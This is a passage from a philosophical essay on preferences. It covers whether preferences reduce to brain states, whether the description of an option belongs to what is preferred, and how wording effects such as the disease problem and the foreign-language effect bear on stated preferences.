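Kim regards psychology as legitimate and proposes local reductions, in which the bridge law begins "if x is human" and links a preference to a neural state in humans only. Endicott explains that this strategy replaces pain in general with human pain as the better candidate for reduction. We could likewise reduce human and octopus preferences for crab separately. Kim's argument leaves us either to identify preference in general with the whole list of its realisers or to say that "prefers crab" expresses a useful concept that doesn't pick out any single property. Kim compares the second option to our view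 of tables, which exist even though there are no laws about tables as such.

Preferences may also split into different kinds within a species. Kim concedes that brains differ from person to person, and that one person's brain changes over time. Suppose Ruth has a stroke that destroys the tissue behind her wish, and over several months another region takes over its function. She worries about Joan exactly as she used to. For Fodor, she is in the same kind of state as before. For Kim, her state falls under the same concept but belongs to a different neural kind, so anything we had learned about her wish, such as how well it survives tiredness, would need checking again. Joan's brother would have no reason to complain that Ruth had broken her promise, because he never cared which part of her brain was involved.

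### Lewis's populations

The philosopher David Lewis takes a middle position. He defines a mental state as whatever state occupies a certain causal role. One neural state occupies the role of preferring crab in people and another occupies it in octopuses, so each is the preference in its own species, much as the capital is Paris in France and Lima in Peru. In *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis called himself both a realist and a reductive materialist about the mind, so he did not think that identifying wants with neural states explained them away.

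Lewis tied the role to a population. In an earlier paper he had imagined a madman whose pain makes him think about mathematics and snap his fingers, and who has no inclination to stop the pain. Lewis says the man is in pain because he is in the state that plays the role of pain in people generally. *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983) extends this to beliefs and desires. Lewis had asked how the physical facts about a man called Karl determine what Karl believes and wants, and he now said this was the right question only if Karl was one of a kind. If Ruth is severely depressed, she might therefore do nothing for Joan and still want her to be happy, because Ruth is in the state that leads most people to look after their friends.

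Ruth's stroke is a harder case for this view. Lewis gives several considerations for choosing a population, among them that it should be a natural kind, such as a species, and that the individual should not be exceptional in it. The state that fills the role is the one Ruth has lost if the population is all human beings, but the one she has now if it is people who have recovered from similar strokes. The considerations conflict, so there may be no determinate answer to whether she has the wish, even though nothing about her conduct is in doubt.

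In *Of Mice and Madmen*, Elliott raises a larger problem. On Lewis's account, the correct way to match physical states to mental ones is the one that makes common-sense psychology most nearly true of the population. Suppose we would match state N with wishing a friend well and state K with wishing her ill. Now define N* as N in everybody except Ruth and K in Ruth, and define K* as the reverse. Matching N* with goodwill and K* with ill will fits billions of people almost as well as the original matching, because only Ruth's states have swapped. But Ruth is in N, which for her is K*, so she now counts as wishing her friend Joan ill. Elliott argues that similar redefinitions could make anyone count as having any desires at all.

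He does not think this refutes Lewis. One remedy he considers is to take into account how natural the physical states are, which would presumably count against N*. This is close to the restriction on contrived variables that Clarke pressed functionalists to accept or reject. Without some such restriction, no one's preference could survive reduction, because no one would have had a determinate preference to begin with.

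### Churchland's alchemists

Fodor, Kim and Lewis all accept that Ruth wants something, but Paul Churchland does not. In *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981), he argues that our ordinary talk of beliefs and desires is a theory, that it is radically false, and that a mature neuroscience will replace it rather than reduce it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism*, Wilfrid Sellars had already suggested in 1956 that our conception of the mind comes from a theoretical framework we inherit from our culture, although he thought the framework was correct. Paul Feyerabend argued in 1963 that it might be badly wrong.

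Churchland judges common-sense psychology as he would any other theory. He argues that it explains almost nothing about sleep, mental illness, memory or how people learn, that it has barely advanced since the ancient Greeks, and that it fits poorly with physics, chemistry and biology, which increasingly fit with each other.

He also answers people who defend desires by defining them functionally. Alchemists believed that spirits gave metals their properties. When chemists attacked the theory, an alchemist could have said that having the spirit of mercury was a functional state, whatever state makes a thing shine and melt when heated. Things made of many different materials do that, so no chemical discovery could have refuted him. But this defence would only have protected a bad theory. Similarly, being able to define "wanting Joan to be happy" by its role does not show that this is the right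 way to classify Ruth's behaviour.

The strongest prediction for Ruth would be that neuroscientists learn to forecast her phone calls better than anyone who relies on her wants, and that their account describes many interacting processes, none of which represents Joan's being happy or plays the same role from week to week. Then "Ruth still has the preference she had before" would be false, because she had no such preference before. Asking whether it had survived would be like asking whether a patient with epilepsy still has the same demon. Churchland thought questions about how we ought to live would remain, but he expected us to reconstruct them in neuroscientific terms. Ruth's promise to Joan's father would then need restating too.

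The usual reply is that a successful reduction vindicates what it reduces. When physicists explained heat as molecular motion, they gave up caloric, the fluid earlier theorists had identified with heat, but they kept temperature and could now explain why thermometers work. Finding a neural state that did what we expect of Ruth's wish would likewise confirm that she has the wish. This reply correctly answers anyone who thinks that explaining a preference abolishes it, but it doesn't answer Churchland, who predicts that the reduction will fail. Some cases also fall between vindication and abolition, since a reducing theory often corrects the theory it reduces. Kim says that we should speak of replacement only when the corrections are extreme. If neuroscientists found that Ruth's wish was less steady than she believed, they would be correcting her account of it.

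van der Burg and Eardley (2000), in *Does the Man on the Clapham Omnibus have a Labcoat in his Closet?*, attack the argument earlier on. They accept that it is valid, but deny that common-sense psychology is an empirical theory at all. Even if it is one, Churchland's list of failures counts more heavily against some parts of it than others. Nobody ever said that people sleep because of what they prefer, so our ignorance about sleep is poor evidence that Ruth has no preferences. The predictions that matter here concern what people choose, and common-sense psychology does much better with those.

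### One signal for food and money

The nearest thing to a candidate for N comes from neuroeconomics, which studies how brains make choices. Levy and Glimcher, in *The root of all value* (2012), pooled data from 13 brain-imaging studies and concluded that part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low on the midline behind the forehead, represents the subjective values of different rewards on a common scale. On this view, the brain compares a meal with a sum of money by placing both on that scale.

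Bartra, McGuire and Kable analysed 206 published studies in *The valuation system* (2013). Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and part of the striatum, a structure deeper in the brain, mostly rose with subjective value. This held both when people were deciding and when they received the outcome, and for money as well as basic rewards such as food. In other regions, including the anterior insula, the studies reported both rises and falls more often than chance would predict. Bartra and colleagues suggest that these regions may respond to how arousing or noticeable an outcome is, whether good or bad.

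This is good evidence that something in human brains correlates with subjective value across kinds of reward, but much weaker evidence for a bridge law. Scanners measure changes in blood oxygen over patches of tissue that contain very many neurons, so different arrangements of neurons could produce the same reading. An octopus has no prefrontal cortex, so any reduction that relied on this region would be local in Kim's sense. A common currency signal also doesn't show what is being valued. If Ruth values an hour's conversation that cheers Joan up exactly as much as a good dinner, the signal should be equally strong for both, and a scientist who knew only its strength could not tell which one Ruth was thinking of. Reducing Ruth's wish for Joan to be happy would also require finding what in Ruth's brain represents Joan's happiness.

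Hayden and Niv (2021) dispute the idea of a common currency in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex (or anywhere else in the brain)*. They accept that the activity of many neurons varies with value, but deny that this shows that the brain computes values and uses them to choose. Many models of choice use simple rules and assign no overall value to anything. An animal can also learn what to do in a situation without working out what each option is worth. Ruth may have learned to ask about Joan's sister whenever Joan sounds low, without her brain scoring that question against the alternatives. Hayden and Niv claim that brains do not rely on such values by default, so people may still compute them on occasion.

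If they are right, economists lose an inner quantity that some had hoped to measure, but it doesn't follow that Ruth has no preferences. A utility function only summarises a ranking, and Ruth could have the ranking without neurons that encode the numbers. On Guala's account, she would need only the right disposition. The greater difficulty is that a brain that has learned what to do in familiar situations may not have a ranking that extends to new ones. Suppose Joan moves abroad, and cheering her up now takes an expensive flight instead of a phone call. Ruth will do something, and afterwards we can describe what she did as a preference. But perhaps nothing in her brain before the move settled whether she preferred Joan's happiness to the price of the ticket.

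## Is the description of an option part of what is preferred?

Ruth's preference has an object, whatever the preference consists in, and any object can be described in more than one way. Most decision theorists accept description invariance, the requirement that a person's preferences not depend on how an option is described. The economist Kenneth Arrow, in *Risk Perception in Psychology and Economics* (1982), used the logicians' word "extensionality" for it. On his version, describing a set of options differently shouldn't change what a rational person chooses from it. *Against extensionality* (Bermúdez 2022) quotes the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who wrote in 1986 that invariance is "normatively indispensable", meaning that any theory of how people ought to choose must include it, even though people often violate it.

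The ordinary word "wants" doesn't seem to meet this requirement. Oedipus wants to marry Jocasta, who is his mother, but it would be wrong to say that he wants to marry his mother.

### Oedipus and Jocasta

In one sense, Oedipus does want to marry his mother, since the woman he wants to marry is in fact his mother. But on this reading, the sentence "Oedipus wants to marry his mother" identifies the woman and leaves out how he thinks of her, which we need to know to explain what he does.

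Decision theorists can explain Oedipus's preferences by taking his ignorance into account. Suppose he gives marrying Jocasta a value of 10 if she is no relation and −100 if she is his mother, gives staying single a value of 0, and thinks there is one chance in a thousand that she is his mother. Marrying Jocasta is then worth 0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × (−100) = 9.89 to him, so he prefers it to staying single, while marrying his mother is worth −100. When he learns the truth, the probability rises to 1 and the value of marrying Jocasta falls to −100. His preference about Jocasta reverses even though the values he started with haven't changed.

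So we can fairly demand invariance only across descriptions that the agent knows fit the same option. Ruth doesn't know that Joan is the novelist J. M. Carrow, so she might write a savage review of Carrow's latest book and look forward to publishing it. If she tears it up on learning who Carrow is, she has been consistent throughout. According to Bermúdez, even laboratory subjects who respond differently to two wordings typically back-pedal when someone points out that the wordings are equivalent.

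### Penelope's two patients

Ignorance about who is who also causes trouble for the ex ante Pareto principle, which many economists and philosophers use to judge policies. Under this principle, we should not choose a policy if another gives everyone prospects at least as good and gives someone better ones. A person's prospects are their expected welfare, given the decision-maker's probabilities. Mahtani (2020), in *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle*, argues that the principle is incomplete because a person's prospects can depend on how we name that person.

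In one of Mahtani's examples, a doctor called Penelope is expecting two patients, Alice and Belinda, who have the same acute illness. She has one dose of the medicine. A full dose would give either patient a welfare of 10, half a dose 4, and no dose 0. The receptionist rings to say that a Ms Smith has arrived and that a Ms Jones will be late. Penelope knows that these are her two patients, but she thinks Ms Smith is equally likely to be Alice or Belinda. She can give the whole dose to Ms Smith or split it between the two patients.

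| Patient, as Penelope names her | Prospects under "first come, first served" | Prospects under "split" |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 | 4 |
| Belinda | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 4 |
| Ms Smith | 10 | 4 |
| Ms Jones | 0 | 4 |

Penelope can think of the same two patients as Alice and Belinda or as Ms Smith and Ms Jones. If she uses their first names, "first come, first served" is better for both of them, and the principle rules out splitting the dose. If she uses their surnames, "first come, first served" is much worse for Ms Jones, and the principle rules out neither policy.

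One response is that some names are the right ones to use. Mahtani rejects this because choosing them would require a moral decision about which characteristics of people matter, whereas the principle was attractive because it seemed to need only a concern for each person's prospects. She considers two other ways to complete the principle, both of which use acceptable sets of names. A set is acceptable if each person has exactly one name in it and the decision-maker knows this. On what she calls the subvaluationist reading, a policy is superior if it is superior under at least one acceptable set. On the supervaluationist reading, it must be superior under all of them.

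The subvaluationist reading is far too strong, because new names are easy to make. Mahtani constructs them from a coin that someone has dropped under a sofa. Suppose Penelope has now met her patients and is thinking of giving Alice the full dose. Let "the heads patient" be Alice if the coin landed heads and Belinda if it landed tails, and let "the tails patient" be the other one. Under these names, each patient has prospects of 5 if Alice gets everything and 4 if Penelope splits the dose, so giving Alice everything is superior, even though Belinda, who is standing in front of Penelope, will get nothing. New names can redistribute the expected welfare but can't change its total, so a policy with a larger total will be superior under some set of names. Mahtani concludes that on this reading the principle is equivalent to a version of utilitarianism on which we should maximise the total.

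She prefers the supervaluationist reading, on which the principle doesn't determine which of Penelope's policies to choose. This is a loss for anyone who hoped it would settle such cases. The example also complicates what we said about Oedipus. Penelope can remove the disagreement between those two sets of names by walking to the foyer and finding out who Ms Smith is. But she will always be uncertain about something, if only a coin toss, so she will always be able to name the same people in ways that give them different prospects.

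### Agamemnon's one act

Agamemnon's problem isn't ignorance. In Aeschylus's play, he is leading a fleet to Troy when the wind drops, and a prophet tells him that he must sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia to the goddess Artemis. Bermúdez attributes two preferences to him:

- He prefers following Artemis's will to failing his ships and people.
- He prefers failing his ships and people to murdering his daughter.

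Agamemnon prefers following Artemis's will to refusing, and he prefers refusing to murdering his daughter. He knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter would be the same act. If we replace both descriptions with "the sacrifice", he prefers the sacrifice to refusing and also prefers refusing to the sacrifice.

Frederic Schick discussed a case from the Spanish Civil War in *Understanding Action* (1991). George Orwell had the chance to shoot an enemy soldier who was running along a trench, half dressed and holding up his trousers. Orwell had come to Spain to shoot Fascists, but a man holding up his trousers struck him as a fellow human being, and he didn't fire. He never doubted that the man was an enemy soldier. Schick thought that to explain what people do, we need to know how they understand their situation as well as what they believe and desire.

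Bermúdez argues that preferences like Agamemnon's can be rational. On his view, we rank outcomes as we frame them, meaning as we describe or conceive of them, and we always conceive of our options in some way when we choose. Agamemnon's three framed outcomes form an ordinary ranking, with following Artemis first, failing the ships second and murder last. Bermúdez calls such preferences quasi-cyclical, because they would form a cycle only if we ignored the frames. He adds that we have preferences for reasons, and that we can see some reasons only within a particular frame. Macbeth, for instance, sees a reason to kill King Duncan when he thinks of it as bravely taking the throne, but hardly sees it when he thinks of Duncan as his guest. Someone facing a complicated decision should be sensitive to all the reasons, and so should frame the decision in more than one way. If this process leads to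 quasi-cyclical preferences, Bermúdez says, they are rational because the process is.

That last step is doubtful. A conscientious juror may consider each witness carefully and end up believing two things that can't both be true. Her care is admirable, but she would still have to give up one of the beliefs. Bermúdez could reply that there is only one set of facts for the juror to get right, whereas a father's reasons and a commander's reasons may not combine into a single ranking. But if they don't, it seems more natural to say that Agamemnon has no overall preference between sacrificing Iphigenia and refusing. Critics of Bermúdez have made this point, arguing that he has described conflicting values and that a person whose values conflict may simply have an incomplete ranking.

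Philip Pettit had suggested something similar about a more ordinary conflict. In the version that Mamou (2018) gives in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, John wants to go to the cinema but also wants not to go, because his mother was hoping to spend the evening with him and will be disappointed. Pettit denies that this is a failure of invariance, because he thinks our preferences respond to the properties of an option. Going out would be fun and would disappoint John's mother, and he can care about both properties without ranking the same option in two places. Similarly, the sacrifice has the properties of obeying Artemis and killing Iphigenia. Hausman's definition of a preference as a total evaluation leads to the same conclusion, since Agamemnon's horror and his sense of duty are each only part of his evaluation of the act.

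Which account is right might still matter to a forecaster. Suppose one messenger asks Agamemnon whether he will obey Artemis, and another asks whether he will murder his daughter. He reliably says yes to the first and no to the second, while knowing that they are asking about the same act. Saying only that his ranking is incomplete leaves out how his answers depend on the description, which Bermúdez's account includes. But it would be odd to call those answers rational, because he must either sacrifice Iphigenia or not, however the act is described.

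Bermúdez's account of self-control is more attractive. A man at a party prefers another drink to a clear head in the morning. He also prefers having successfully resisted the drink to having it, although he knows that resisting would give him the clear head. If he thinks of staying sober as a victory over temptation, he can do what he most prefers without extra willpower. Thinking this way probably does help people. But Bermúdez suggests that the man may value resisting because it is virtuous, or because it is a sign that he will resist again, and these are facts about staying sober beyond the clear head it brings. If he kept all these facts in mind, he could have a single ranking of staying sober, however it was described. On this reading, reframing helps because it draws his attention to something he already cared about, and the description need not be part of what he prefers.

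### The last apple

So far, redescription has made preferences look inconsistent, but people also use it to make them look consistent again. In a much-discussed case from Amartya Sen, a dinner guest can take the last apple in the basket or take nothing, and she politely takes nothing. If there had been two apples, she would have taken one. Adding an apple that she doesn't take would apparently reverse her preference between the other apple and nothing, which violates the standard conditions on consistent choice.

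The obvious remedy is to describe the options more finely. She prefers taking an apple when another is left to taking nothing, and she prefers taking nothing to taking the last apple. This gives her a consistent ranking.

Dividing one option into two like this differs from what Bermúdez does with Agamemnon. Both descriptions of the sacrifice are true of the same act, but the guest can't both take the last apple and take an apple while leaving one. Someone who insists on description invariance can therefore accept the finer options in the guest's case. The guest would decline the last apple however her host worded the offer, because she cares about a real difference between the two baskets.

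Another of Sen's examples looks similar, but here the choice changes because the man's beliefs change. He would accept an invitation to tea from someone he barely knows, but he stays at home if the acquaintance offers him a choice of tea or cocaine. He has learned something about the house from the longer menu, just as Oedipus learned something about Jocasta from the messenger. The guest at dinner, by contrast, learns nothing from the apples that affects how good they would taste.

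Sen (1993) concluded in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. An observer who saw only which apples a guest took from a basket could not tell whether the guest was polite or confused.

Another way to account for norms, proposed by Bossert and Suzumura (2008) in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, is to leave the options as they were and add a list of choices that a norm forbids. Each entry pairs a menu with an option, so the guest's list contains "the apple, from a basket with one apple". She then chooses the best option that the list does not forbid. Throughout the evening she prefers an apple to nothing, but politeness prevents her from taking one when it is the only apple in the basket.

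Bossert and Suzumura's account fits exactly the same choices as the redescription, but the two differ about what the guest prefers when she leaves the last apple. According to the redescription, she prefers to leave it, while according to their account she would rather have it. Hausman counts her concern for manners as part of what goes into a preference, so he would presumably say that she prefers to leave it. A host deciding whether to urge her to take the apple would want to know which was right, and would learn more by asking her than by watching her choose.

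### Broome's rule

If we may redescribe options to restore consistency, it is hard to know where to stop. John Broome raised this problem in *Weighing Goods* (1991) with the example of Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. Cities bore him and mountains frighten him, but he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could have gone mountaineering. Choosing Rome over mountaineering seems cultured to him, not cowardly. If we divide staying at home into a cowardly and a non-cowardly version, his ranking is consistent, with the non-cowardly version first, then Rome, then mountaineering, then the cowardly version.

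In *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, Filipović (2024) compares Maurice with Herb, an investor who cares only about his returns. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. He explains that he likes the idea of Fiat when the alternative is Renault and hates it when the alternative is Volkswagen. Most of us would say Herb is irrational. But if we may count staying at home as two different options for Maurice, we may also count Fiat shares as two different options for Herb. He then ranks Fiat-instead-of-Renault first, followed by Renault, Volkswagen and Fiat-instead-of-Volkswagen, and this ranking is also consistent.

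The same trick works for any set of choices. Suppose someone chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. We can label each option with its alternative, so that "A instead of B" and "A instead of C" are different outcomes. There are now six outcomes, and each occurs in only one of the three choices. A ranking that puts the three chosen outcomes above the three rejected ones fits every choice. With more options, we only need more labels. If every pattern of choice is consistent under some description, requiring consistency rules out no choices.

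This matters most to people who think rationality is only a matter of consistency. Broome (1993), in *Can a Humean be moderate?*, calls them moderate Humeans. They hold that no preference is irrational on its own, but that some combinations are. Extreme Humeans don't object to any combination. If we can always redescribe the options, moderate Humeans have nothing left to object to and become extreme ones.

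Broome's remedy is to treat two outcomes as distinct exactly when some difference between them would rationally justify preferring one to the other. He calls such a difference a justifier. If turning down the mountains to stay at home really is cowardly, then staying at home is worse in that case, and Maurice has a justifier. Herb doesn't have one, because a Fiat share earns the same return whatever else he could have bought. Having the share therefore counts as one outcome, and his preferences are inconsistent.

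The rule stops the trick, but whether it assumes what is at issue depends on what we use it for. If we want to use consistency to identify irrational preferences, it does assume this, because we can't apply the rule to Herb until we have decided that it would be irrational to prefer one kind of Fiat share to the other. Broome accepts this, and he introduced the rule partly to argue that moderate Humeans need such judgements. He also has an independent basis for making them, since he ties justifiers to whatever affects how good an outcome is. Someone who shares his theory of goodness can therefore use the rule without arguing in a circle.

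Even then, it isn't always clear how to apply it. In a variation Filipović describes, Maurice isn't worried about cowardice. He expects that if he stays at home he will watch a documentary about mountains, and he would feel silly doing that after refusing to climb one. To decide whether feeling silly makes staying at home worse in a way that justifies a preference, we have to know whether the value of the outcome has changed. Filipović argues that we can't find that out without first deciding whether Maurice may rationally distinguish the two outcomes. If feeling silly counts, it is hard to see why Herb's hatred of buying Fiat in preference to Volkswagen doesn't.

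James Dreier hoped to avoid these judgements by asking Maurice whether he would prefer staying at home to mountaineering if staying involved no cowardice, a choice Maurice could never face. If he would, cowardice makes the difference, and his redescribed preferences are consistent. The question is sensible for Maurice, but Herb can pass the test too, because he can sincerely say that he prefers Fiat-instead-of-Renault to Volkswagen. Mamou adds that the test can fail someone who seems just as reasonable as Maurice. Mauricette makes the same choices, but she chooses home over Rome because she feels homesick in Italy whenever she knows she could have stayed at home. In her case we need to divide the Rome option, and she might well prefer skiing to staying at home under any description. Dreier could test every option this way, but that would demand a great deal of people making ordinary choices.

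Mamou answers that decision theory already assumes a description that includes everything relevant to the agent, and leaves it to some other theory to settle which descriptions are acceptable. Filipović objects that the shares on offer beside Fiat are extremely relevant to Herb, so he still satisfies transitivity unless the other theory rules out his description, and it would need reasons like Broome's to do so. Filipović would rather give up the finer descriptions and accept that only some kinds of decision require transitivity. The requirement could then apply to Herb when he is buying shares but not to Maurice when he is deciding where to spend his holiday. This proposal still needs an account of which kinds of decision require transitivity.

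Bossert and Suzumura's method doesn't avoid the problem either. A norm that forbids Herb to buy Fiat when Volkswagen is available would be enough to make his choices fit the ranking Fiat, Renault, Volkswagen. Bossert and Suzumura say they don't recommend every norm their method can express, so the question of which finer outcomes to allow becomes a question about which norms to respect.

### Grain and prediction

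All these proposals try to find the right way to divide up a person's options. *Reply to Hausman* (2023), a short contribution to the debate about whether preferences are mental states, argues instead that economists should choose the grain of the options, meaning how finely they divide them, only to capture people's choices in the setting that interests them. This is because the grain at which someone's preferences are stable and predict their choices may not be the grain at which they have a corresponding mental state, though economists want both.

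At dinner, for example, including "the last apple" as an option helps us predict what the guest will do, but she may have no standing attitude to last apples. She may only like apples and dislike being rude, and that may be enough to explain her choices. According to *Reply to Hausman*, we should usually expect this kind of explanation. Preferences can help us find patterns in someone's choices, but the mental states that explain those patterns will mostly be attitudes to particular aspects of the options.

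This standard also gives economists a reason not to label every option with its alternatives. The labels fit every choice Herb has already made, but we can't use them to predict what he will do when he sees a new pair of shares, because both outcomes will be new. An economist who wants to predict his next purchase will look for a coarser description that covers both old and new choices, and can do so without judging whether Herb is rational.

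However, someone who wants to criticise Herb can't use this standard in place of Broome's rule. If Herb reliably buys a Fiat when the alternative is a Renault and refuses it when the alternative is a Volkswagen, the economist has a good reason to treat buying the Fiat as a different option in each case, and the inconsistency disappears from the model. The same could happen with wording. If Agamemnon's answer reliably depended on which messenger asked the question, a model designed only to fit his answers would contain two options where he knows there is one act. We couldn't then state Tversky and Kahneman's complaint about such answers in the model, because it would no longer contain one option under two descriptions. To make the complaint, we would have to go back to what Agamemnon knows and cares about.

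The head of department who ranked Smith, Jones and Brown differently after seeing their scores on a single sheet is in much the same position. Someone who only wants to predict appointments may treat "Smith on the sheet" and "Smith in a pairwise comparison" as different options, but the head is trying to hire the best colleague, and Smith will be the same colleague either way.

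## Do stated preferences hold when only the wording changes?

Psychologists can measure how wording affects what people say they prefer, and it affects their answers a good deal, often in a predictable direction. It is harder to tell whether the preference itself changes, because people can answer two questions differently without having changed their minds.

### Six hundred lives

The most famous test is in Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine a disease that would probably kill 600 Americans, and to choose between two programmes for fighting it. 152 students read descriptions of the programmes in terms of how many people would be saved, and another 155 read descriptions in terms of how many would die.

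| Wording | Certain programme | Gamble | Share choosing the certain programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Saved" | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance of saving 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody | 72% |
| "Die" | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 die | 22% |

If 200 of the 600 survive, 400 die, so the two certain programmes look like the same programme described in two ways, as do the two gambles. Each student saw only one version, so none contradicted themselves. But if the two groups were alike, at least half the students (72 − 22 = 50 per cent) would have chosen the certain programme in one wording and the gamble in the other.

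Tversky and Kahneman explained this with prospect theory, on which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each extra life gained or lost matters less than the one before. The word "saved" encourages people to start from 600 deaths and count gains, while "die" encourages them to start from no deaths and count losses. Suppose that saving n lives is worth √n and losing n lives is worth −√n. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth 14.1, and the gamble is worth 1/3 × 24.5 = 8.2, so the certain programme is better. In the other wording, losing 400 people for certain is worth −20, and the gamble is worth 2/3 × −24.5 = −16.3, so the gamble is better. (The full theory also adjusts the probabilities and makes losses count for more than gains.)

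They found something similar with money. They offered 85 people a game with a 75 per cent chance of ending with no prize and a 25 per cent chance of reaching a second stage. Players had to choose in advance between $30 for certain and an 80 per cent chance of $45 if they reached that stage, and 74 per cent chose the $30. Another 81 people chose between a 25 per cent chance of $30 and a 20 per cent chance of $45. The odds and prizes were the same as in the game, since 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20, but only 42 per cent preferred the chance of $30. One person in ten played for real money.

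### Thirty-six samples

The disease problem has replicated well. In *Investigating variation in replicability*, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) repeated it with 6,344 people in 36 samples, 25 from the United States and 11 from other countries. The difference between the two wordings was statistically significant in 86 per cent of the samples, and never in the opposite direction. The effect size, which compares the gap between the two groups with the variation within them, was 0.60, about half the original 1.13. It was similar in the United States and elsewhere, and in laboratories and online.

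Moral judgements also depend on wording. McDonald (2021) pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants and found an average effect of 0.50 on the same scale when different people saw each version. Journals seem to have published positive results more readily than negative ones, so the true average may be smaller.

Klein and colleagues also repeated an experiment that Donald Rugg reported in 1941. In it, 62 per cent of Americans answered "no" when asked whether the United States should allow speeches against democracy, but only 46 per cent answered "yes" when asked whether it should forbid them. The effect was 0.65 in Rugg's data and 1.96 in the replication, far larger than in the disease problem. But it is less clear that Rugg's two questions mean the same thing. Forbidding a speech suggests passing a law and punishing the speaker, whereas a government might decline to allow one by refusing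 a permit. Someone who opposes both the speeches and the punishments could consistently answer "no" to both questions.

### Exactly 200 or at least 200

Similar doubts apply to the disease problem. Mandel (2015), in *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, objects that the two certain programmes are the same only if "200 people will be saved" means exactly 200 will be. Numbers often have a looser meaning in conversation. If Ruth says she has £20 for a taxi and turns out to have £25, she hasn't lied. Saving at least 200 people is better than letting at least 400 die, so people who read the numbers this way have a good reason to choose the certain programme in the first wording and the gamble in the second.

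In one of Mandel's experiments, people made a similar choice about 600 people in a war zone and then reported how they had understood the number in the certain option. Sixty-four per cent had read it as "at least", 30 per cent as "exactly" and 6 per cent as "at most". Wording affected the choices of those who had read it as "at least" but not those who had read it as "exactly". This suggests that the effect of wording depends on how people interpret the number, though some may have picked the reading that made their earlier choice look sensible.

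A more direct test is to add the word "exactly" to the question. When Mandel did this, 59 per cent chose the certain option in the "saved" version and 43 per cent in the "die" version, compared with 58 and 26 per cent under the original wording. The gap fell from 32 points to 16, but he had only about 38 people in each condition, and the reduction was not statistically significant. Simmons and Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, repeated the test with about 98 people in each condition and still found a strong effect of wording. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had already used "exactly" in a classroom version, where over two years 63 per cent of his students chose to save 200 people for certain, but only 25 per cent chose to let 400 die.

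Another remedy is to mention all 600 people in both options. The original description of the certain programme leaves out either the 400 who will die or the 200 who will live, while the description of the gamble covers everyone. In several early experiments, most of them small, the framing effect disappeared when the description of the certain programme mentioned both groups. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* (DeKay and Dou, 2024) found that some of the effect remained, although only 97 people took part in that comparison.

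DeKay (2026) repeated the work with 1,697 American adults in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*. Each person made four choices, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. With the usual wording, people took the gamble in 23.8 per cent of choices in the "saved" version and 47.5 per cent in the "die" version, a gap of 23.7 percentage points. When both options described what would happen to everyone, they took it in 25.0 and 34.9 per cent of choices, a gap of 9.9 points.

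The "at least" reading can't explain those remaining 10 points. If at least 200 of 600 people live and at least 400 die, both numbers must be exact. DeKay suggests that "400 people will not be saved" sounds less bad than "no people will be saved", even to readers who fully understand both phrases. A model that includes this difference accounted for nearly all of the remaining effect. He had not specified that model before collecting his data, but it also fit the 2024 data well.

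So about two-fifths of the usual effect remained in DeKay's experiment. We can't attribute the other three-fifths entirely to people reading "200" as "at least 200", because mentioning everyone also changes how good or bad the certain option sounds. In other versions, which used only the word "saved", 11 per cent of choices were for the gamble when the question described the certain option by the people it saved and the gamble by its chance of saving nobody. This rose to 62 per cent when the question described the certain option by the people it failed to save and the gamble by its chance of saving everyone. Changing which half of the facts the question mentioned had a much larger effect than replacing "saved" with "die".

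### Half full and half empty

Two complete and logically equivalent descriptions can give a listener different information. In *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) point out that speakers don't choose their words at random. For example, people are more likely to call a cup "half empty" if it was full before, and "half full" if it was empty before. The wording can therefore give the listener evidence about whether the cup was full or empty before, which the amount of water in it doesn't.

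In an earlier experiment, Sher and McKenzie described a research team to some people as very impressive and to others as very unimpressive, and asked them all to report the team's record to a manager. People were more likely to mention the number of successful projects if they had been told the team was impressive. A manager who hears "30 of its 50 projects succeeded" therefore has some reason to think better of the team than one who hears "20 of its 50 projects failed".

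The same could happen with medical advice. Suppose Joan needs an operation and her surgeon tells Ruth that 85 per cent of patients survive it. Ruth may reasonably infer that this is a good rate for such operations. She may be less hopeful if the surgeon says instead that 15 per cent die. If she encourages Joan to have the operation only in the first case, she is responding to evidence about the operation, and her concern for Joan is the same in both cases.

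Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects*, note that listeners draw accurate conclusions from a speaker's choice of words, but that earlier research left it less clear whether those conclusions cause the different evaluations. The words might also affect people more directly, by bringing pleasant or unpleasant things to mind. One way to find out would be to tell Ruth the average survival rate for such operations. If she had been using the surgeon's words to guess that rate, the effect should shrink.

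This account works less well for the disease problem. There the speaker describes both programmes in terms of lives saved or both in terms of deaths, so it isn't obvious why the wording would recommend one over the other. McKenzie and colleagues accept that nobody has yet shown that it does.

### The footbridge in a second language

Translation changes all the words but is meant to keep the question the same. *Your Morals Depend on Language* (Costa et al., 2014) used the footbridge dilemma, where the only way to stop a trolley from killing five people is to push a heavy man off a bridge into its path. People who read the dilemma in a foreign language were considerably more willing to push him than those who read it in their native language. Language made little difference in a milder dilemma, where people could save the five by switching the trolley to a track where it would kill one person.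 *The foreign language effect on decision-making* (Circi et al., 2021) pooled later experiments and also found that a foreign language made people more willing to sacrifice one person to save several, although the average effect was small.

There are three main explanations:

- **Weaker emotion.** People learn their first language in childhood, alongside fear, affection and scolding, so the thought of pushing a man to his death may horrify them less in a language they learned at school.
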